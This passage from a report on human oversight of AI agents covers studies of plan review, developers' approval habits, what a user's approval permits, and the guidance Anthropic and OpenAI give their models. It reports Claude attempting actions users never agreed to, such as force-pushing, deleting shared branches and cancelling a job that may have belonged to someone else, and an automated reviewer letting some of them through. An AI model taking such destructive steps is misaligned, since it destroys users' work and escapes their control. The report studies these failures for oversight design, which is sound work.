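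The researchers assigned people to four groups. Two groups could edit the agent's plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, and the other two had to accept it as written. Once the plan was set, some groups checked the agent's proposed action at each step and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. In the other groups, the agent carried out the plan by itself.

Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He et al. counted the answer as right if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a plan with any lower rating. The table gives the range of right answers across the four groups, then the share of correct results in each group.

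| Task | Agent's original plan | Right about trusting it | No involvement | Edited plan only | Checked steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
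| Trip | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | about 50% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Participants in all four groups were right half the time, no more often than someone who trusted every original plan without reading it would have been. Letting them edit the plan didn't help, and checking each step didn't make them better at telling whether the final result was correct.

In the two groups that couldn't edit, only about 13% of judgements on the flawed plans were distrustful, which is close to the share of testers who refused Anthropic's dangerous command. The match is partly a coincidence because the tasks and questions were so different, but it doesn't support the idea that people read plans far more critically than prompts.

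He et al. attribute the missed mistakes to how plausible the plans looked. Every plan had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

Some of this trust was more sensible than the scoring suggests. The flawed credit card plan led to the right result in 78% of cases when nobody intervened, so a person who trusted it usually got the right result. The currency plan is a clearer failure because it never worked unless someone edited it. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so the agent skipped a transaction. The tutorial explained this rule, but people who had forgotten it could know exactly what they wanted and still miss the fault, because the plan appeared to match the request.

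The experiment can't show whether people read more carefully when a task feels risky. All three high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones, so any effect of risk can't be separated from the effect of plan quality.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits fixed the currency task for a few people but made some correct plans worse. On the alarms task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and the agent did the rest. This is another reason not to read much into Claude Code's 39%, since a person who changes or rejects a plan may be adding a mistake rather than removing one.

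On the trip task, reviewing the plan couldn't catch the error, because the plan was correct and the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each step raised success from 6% to 23%, so more than three-quarters of the people who checked still ended up with a wrong result. He and colleagues conclude that involving people during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, but the trip was the only task where involvement during execution had a statistically reliable benefit.

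Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking steps increased effort. People who took part in a stage felt less confident about it and did not get better at judging when to trust the agent.

As in Anthropic's experiment, participants had little to lose. No real credit card was involved, and a good plan or a correct result earned a bonus of five pence.

### Do people do better with stronger agents?

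The agent in He and colleagues' study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now many generations old. Even with a top-rated plan, it got about a third of tasks wrong, often because it entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents would make far fewer such errors, so the study's success rates are a poor guide to today's products. The participants' willingness to trust an orderly plan is still relevant, and it may matter even more as agents improve, because people have less reason to look for mistakes when mistakes are rarer.

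No published study seems to have repeated the four-way comparison with a current agent. The nearest evidence is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people check an agent's finished work. It appears to use the same Magentic-UI sessions as Mozannar and colleagues. In six of the runs where the agent priced aquarium passes, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

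In a later experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that the agent had produced with GPT-5. Half the answers were wrong. Participants saw some answers with the agent's ordinary record of its steps and others with an improved display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

With the improved display, people took less time to find errors, and their overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. But the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came from wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it with the improved display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

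Twelve participants are too few to support firm conclusions. They caught over half of the errors, far more than He and colleagues' participants did, but they had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

An earlier test in the same project suggests why plans can be persuasive. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the answers differed between the two displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A plan describes only process, so a reader can agree with every step of "find the current customers, import them, check the import" without asking who counts as current.

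This suggests asking the reviewer about assumptions directly. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people who used an AI system for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions. A second group had to say how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a comparison group did neither.

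Asking about assumptions reduced people's reliance on faulty output the most, and it didn't increase mental load. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked. Combining the two was no better and may have been worse. The experiment used drafts, which people can discard, but an agent's actions may be harder to undo.

### Experience: skilled monitoring or lost attention?

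People change how they supervise agents as they get used to them. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude run without approving any action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose. People with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of Claude's work, from when it starts until it stops.)

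Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise Claude. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Interviews suggest that some developers do supervise agents as they work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

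The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action.

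Someone who approves actions by hand can also stop Claude by refusing a prompt. If a turn has three prompts and the person refuses 3% of them, about 9% of turns include a refusal. A user who turns off the prompts and then interrupts 9% of turns may therefore stop Claude no more often than before. The averages also don't show that the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt.

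Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 57% watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, so they apparently don't review its actions much more closely than other developers do.

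Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received, and were no more likely to use other protections. They therefore found no sign that experienced users were replacing approvals with better safeguards.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't report reviewing actions more closely either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. All of this is self-reported, and a survey can't establish causes.

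However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve actions of four of the seven types, including destructive commands, without careful review.

Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described supervising an agent less as their confidence in it grew. Several skipped the agent's written reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely would turn them from someone who benefits from AI into someone who maintains it. That objection is reasonable, because an agent that needs constant watching saves little work. But after a period without trouble, people may supervise the agent less even if the next task is riskier.

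The two readings are compatible, because watching an agent and approving its actions catch different mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An experienced owner watching the customer import may see that the totals look wrong and stop it halfway, with little harm done. But a command that deletes the old records may finish in under a second, before even an attentive owner can interrupt.

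## What an approved plan permits when the task changes

The owner of the customer records has approved the agent's plan, except for the deletion. Halfway through the import, the agent finds 60 pairs of records that look like the same customer entered twice. One pair is "Lindqvist Ltd" and "Lindqvist Limited", which share a phone number but have different addresses. The plan doesn't mention duplicates, so the agent has to work out which actions the owner's approval covers.

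### Three readings of a yes

On the narrowest reading, approval covers only the listed steps. The agent imports both records of each pair and mentions them in its final report. It does only what the owner agreed to, although some customers may later get two invoices. But no plan lists everything. To import the customers, the agent may have to create a temporary table or retry a failed connection, and if it took the list literally, it would stop each time. It needs an exception for anything a listed step requires, and someone has to judge what that includes.

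On the widest reading, approving a plan permits any step that serves the stated goal. The owner asked for a tidy set of current customers, so the agent may merge the duplicates. By the same reasoning, it may delete the spare copies from the old database, even though the owner struck that step from the plan an hour earlier. This reading also lets the agent treat its guess about the goal as permission. If the two Lindqvist records are branches with separate service contracts, merging them doesn't help the owner, but the agent would think it was authorised.

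The middle reading allows the listed steps and any others that are routine and reversible. The agent could add a column marking the suspected pairs, because anyone can remove it.

| What the agent could do | Listed steps only | Anything that serves the goal | Listed steps plus routine, reversible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import both records and report the pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark the pairs in a new column | No | Yes | Yes |
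| Merge the pairs but keep the originals | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Merge the pairs and discard the originals | No | Yes | No |
| Delete the spare copies from the old database | No | Yes, unless the owner's edit rules it out | No |

The "perhaps" is there because a reversible step can become hard to reverse. On the first day, the agent can split a merged record by restoring the originals, but after a month of new orders, somebody has to decide which Lindqvist branch placed each one. A reversible change can also set off an irreversible action, for example if the new database emails every customer whose record changes. The owner can undo a merge only if they know about it, so under this reading the agent has to report whatever it added to the plan.

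"Routine" is no easier to define. A database administrator may merge duplicates every week, while the owner of a small firm may never have thought about it.

One approval can also cover many guesses. Suppose the agent is right about each pair 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would merge about three of the 60 pairs wrongly, and would have less than a 5% chance of getting them all right. It would do better to ask the owner about the matching rule, such as "merge only records with the same tax number", and list the pairs that the rule leaves undecided.

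### When a related approval looks like consent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) provides the most direct evidence that scope is hard to judge. The company collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted while working for Anthropic employees, all of which went beyond what the user wanted. Either an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. When Anthropic ran auto mode's automated reviewer on the same actions, the reviewer let through 17% of them, or about nine.

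In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review). Claude tried to force-push, which overwrites the version on the shared server and can erase work there. The user hadn't mentioned force-pushing, but the reviewer took the general request as permission. It made the same mistake when the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

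Another user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. Claude listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Both clean-ups were authorised on the widest reading of a yes, but neither was on the middle reading, because deleting or overwriting work on a shared server may be impossible to undo.

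Sometimes a user clearly consents to an action without specifying its target. One user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. Claude looked through the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Similarly, an owner who says "merge the duplicates" hasn't said which records are duplicates.

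With only 52 actions in the sample, nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. The set contains only overreaching that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often Claude oversteps, and the reviewer might do worse on subtler cases. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison between the reviewer and people, since some of the actions are in the set because an employee refused them.

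A reviewer that judged consent more strictly would interrupt more. The reviewer first makes a quick check, with instructions to block when in doubt. Used alone, that check missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 0.4% for the full review. Over 200 ordinary actions, that is 17 needless blocks instead of about one. Not all of the difference comes from how the two checks treat consent, but Anthropic also tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

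### Asking again after the plan is approved

If neither people nor software can reliably tell which actions an approval covers, a designer can make the agent rely less on that approval. Magentic-UI, the web agent whose users edit the plan before work starts, also uses action guards to ask for approval again just before an action that may be irreversible.

The second question can include facts that nobody had when the user approved the plan. Suppose the owner had left the deletion in the plan. The agent could only have described it there as "delete the remaining old records", but once the command is ready, the agent can report that the command will delete 1,260 rows and that 60 of them are halves of duplicate pairs. *Authorization Closure Graph* applies a similar principle to customer service.

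An action guard doesn't help with the merge, which looks reversible when the agent performs it. It can also interrupt the user too often. The customer-records job has one or two irreversible steps, but sending 200 emails involves 200 of them, and the user will soon suffer from approval fatigue unless the agent can ask about them together.

With renewed approval, the agent stops when the plan no longer fits the work and asks the owner to approve a revised version. For the duplicates, it could show only the new line, "Merge the 60 pairs, keeping both originals", since the owner has already read the rest of the plan. This handles surprises that an action guard would miss, provided the agent recognises that it is about to leave the plan.

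Someone also has to decide which changes cancel an earlier approval. In *What Your AI Approval Button Hides*, a post on an AI product company's blog, Bartak (2026) argues that approval to send a message should lapse if the recipient changes, and that a test should confirm that the software rejects the outdated approval. Bartak reports no results from such a test, and no published experiment seems to have tried renewed approval with real users.

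In the customer-records job, the equivalent of the recipient might be the number of rows a command will delete. If the owner approved the deletion of 1,200 rows and the command now matches 1,260, the agent asks again. An exact rule would also make it ask if the count had changed only because two customers placed orders that morning. A tolerance of 1%, or 12 rows, would ignore those orders and still catch the 60 duplicates, but it would also let the agent delete a dozen invoices that the filter had matched by mistake, without asking.

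Standing rules require an agent to ask before certain actions, whatever plan the user has approved. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask" rule for a tool, and according to Anthropic the resulting prompt appears in every permission mode, including bypass permissions mode. Organisations can apply a similar setting to the connectors that link Claude to outside services. Claude Code also asks by default before running commands that would delete critical folders, though users can turn that prompt off in bypass mode. A "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode.

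Customer stories that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest which actions people choose to restrict. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block commands that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the automated reviewer approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each action by hand when a session touches live systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their stories aren't evidence of how many mistakes the rules prevent.

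OpenAI has taken a similar approach with its always-on agents, called dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for what an agent may do, and a separate check that runs before the agent acts.

The main advantage of a standing rule is that nobody has to interpret what the user meant. If the owner has set an "ask" rule for deletions, the agent can't treat "tidy up the old database" as consent to delete anything. But the rule applies to a kind of command, regardless of its purpose. If the agent merged two customer records with an update command that overwrote one of the addresses, a rule about deletions wouldn't apply. To write a rule for that, the owner would have had to foresee the duplicates, in which case they could have put them in the plan.

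### What developers tell their models about pausing

The two largest developers of coding agents have also published how they want their models to behave when instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

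Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to avoid taking instructions too literally or guessing too freely at what a person wants. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the revised Spec that criticises a model that follows instructions only literally or "privately decides" what a person really wants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the Spec changed because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

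The advice for particular situations differs somewhat. The right-hand column follows Mowshowitz's summary of the Spec.

| Situation | Claude should | OpenAI's GPT models should |
|---|---|---|
| The request is unclear | Find the most plausible meaning, and ask if it is genuinely ambiguous | Cover several meanings if possible, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative |
| The model notices something useful outside the request | Point it out, but not necessarily act on it | Check with the user |
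| The model thinks the user is making a mistake | Voice its concerns, then respect the user's wishes | Warn the user, then leave the decision to them |

The constitution's example for the second row is a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug. Claude should mention other bugs it notices, because the programmer presumably wants all the code to work, but it doesn't have to fix them. With the customer records, Claude should likewise import both records in each pair and tell the owner about the pairs. A GPT model that followed the Spec might prepare a merged list and an unmerged one, or ask which the owner wants.

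The two texts differ most on clear requests that the person may regret. The Spec tells the model to check whenever it expects that the person might not endorse the request on reflection, even if the wording is clear. The constitution advises Claude to ask when a request is ambiguous. If the request is clear but Claude disagrees with it, the constitution recommends voicing concerns and then doing the work as the user wants.

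When a step is irreversible, the timing of the agent's warning matters a lot. An owner who reads "this will also delete 212 invoices" while reviewing the plan can still change their mind before anything is deleted. They have no chance to react if the agent writes that sentence and runs the command in the same turn.

Neither company treats pausing as harmless. Askell and Carlsmith write that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice and that too much caution does real harm. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code says that when the automated reviewer blocks an action, Claude should look for a safer way to continue, without trying to get around the block, rather than halt and wait for the user. If the reviewer stops an agent from deleting the spare customer records, for example, the agent could mark them and carry on with the import. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,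 Claude Code stops the model and turns to the user. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, though that figure doesn't show whether the questions it no longer asks were worth asking.

For destructive steps, Anthropic gives its reviewer stricter instructions than the constitution's general advice to Claude. Anthropic says anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order. This is close to the narrowest reading of the user's approval, while the constitution leaves Claude more room to infer what the user wants. Claude may therefore decide that a deletion is sensible, and the reviewer may block it.

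OpenAI's Spec covers unintended consequences in its principle "Control and communicate side effects". Until October 2026 it was at the root level, which users can't override. OpenAI has now moved it to the user level, where they can do so explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but mentions Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Under the new arrangement, an owner who approves a plan with the line "delete the remaining old records" has arguably accepted that side effect, but hasn't accepted the loss of an address in a merge that the plan never mentioned.

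One rule does remain at the root level: the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This helps prevent honest mistakes such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, which Anthropic includes among the reasons agents do damage. For example, an agent that decides the old customer database is a spare could delete it in good faith.

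The documents also differ in form. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, and keep rules for cases where errors would be so severe that predictability matters more. OpenAI's Spec ranks its principles by who may override them, and Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened the contrast between the two documents. Ranked rules make a model's behaviour easier for users to predict. Judgement works better in cases no rule covers, such as the duplicates, but it can also go wrong, as Anthropic's reviewer did.

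The revised Spec's greater use of context raises the same difficulty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. Mowshowitz adds that the model should avoid overgeneralising from them. An earlier approval is this kind of context, and Anthropic's reviewer made some of its mistakes by inferring too much from one. If the owner merged duplicates in a mailing list last year, the agent has a good reason to suggest merging the 60 pairs, but not to merge them without asking.
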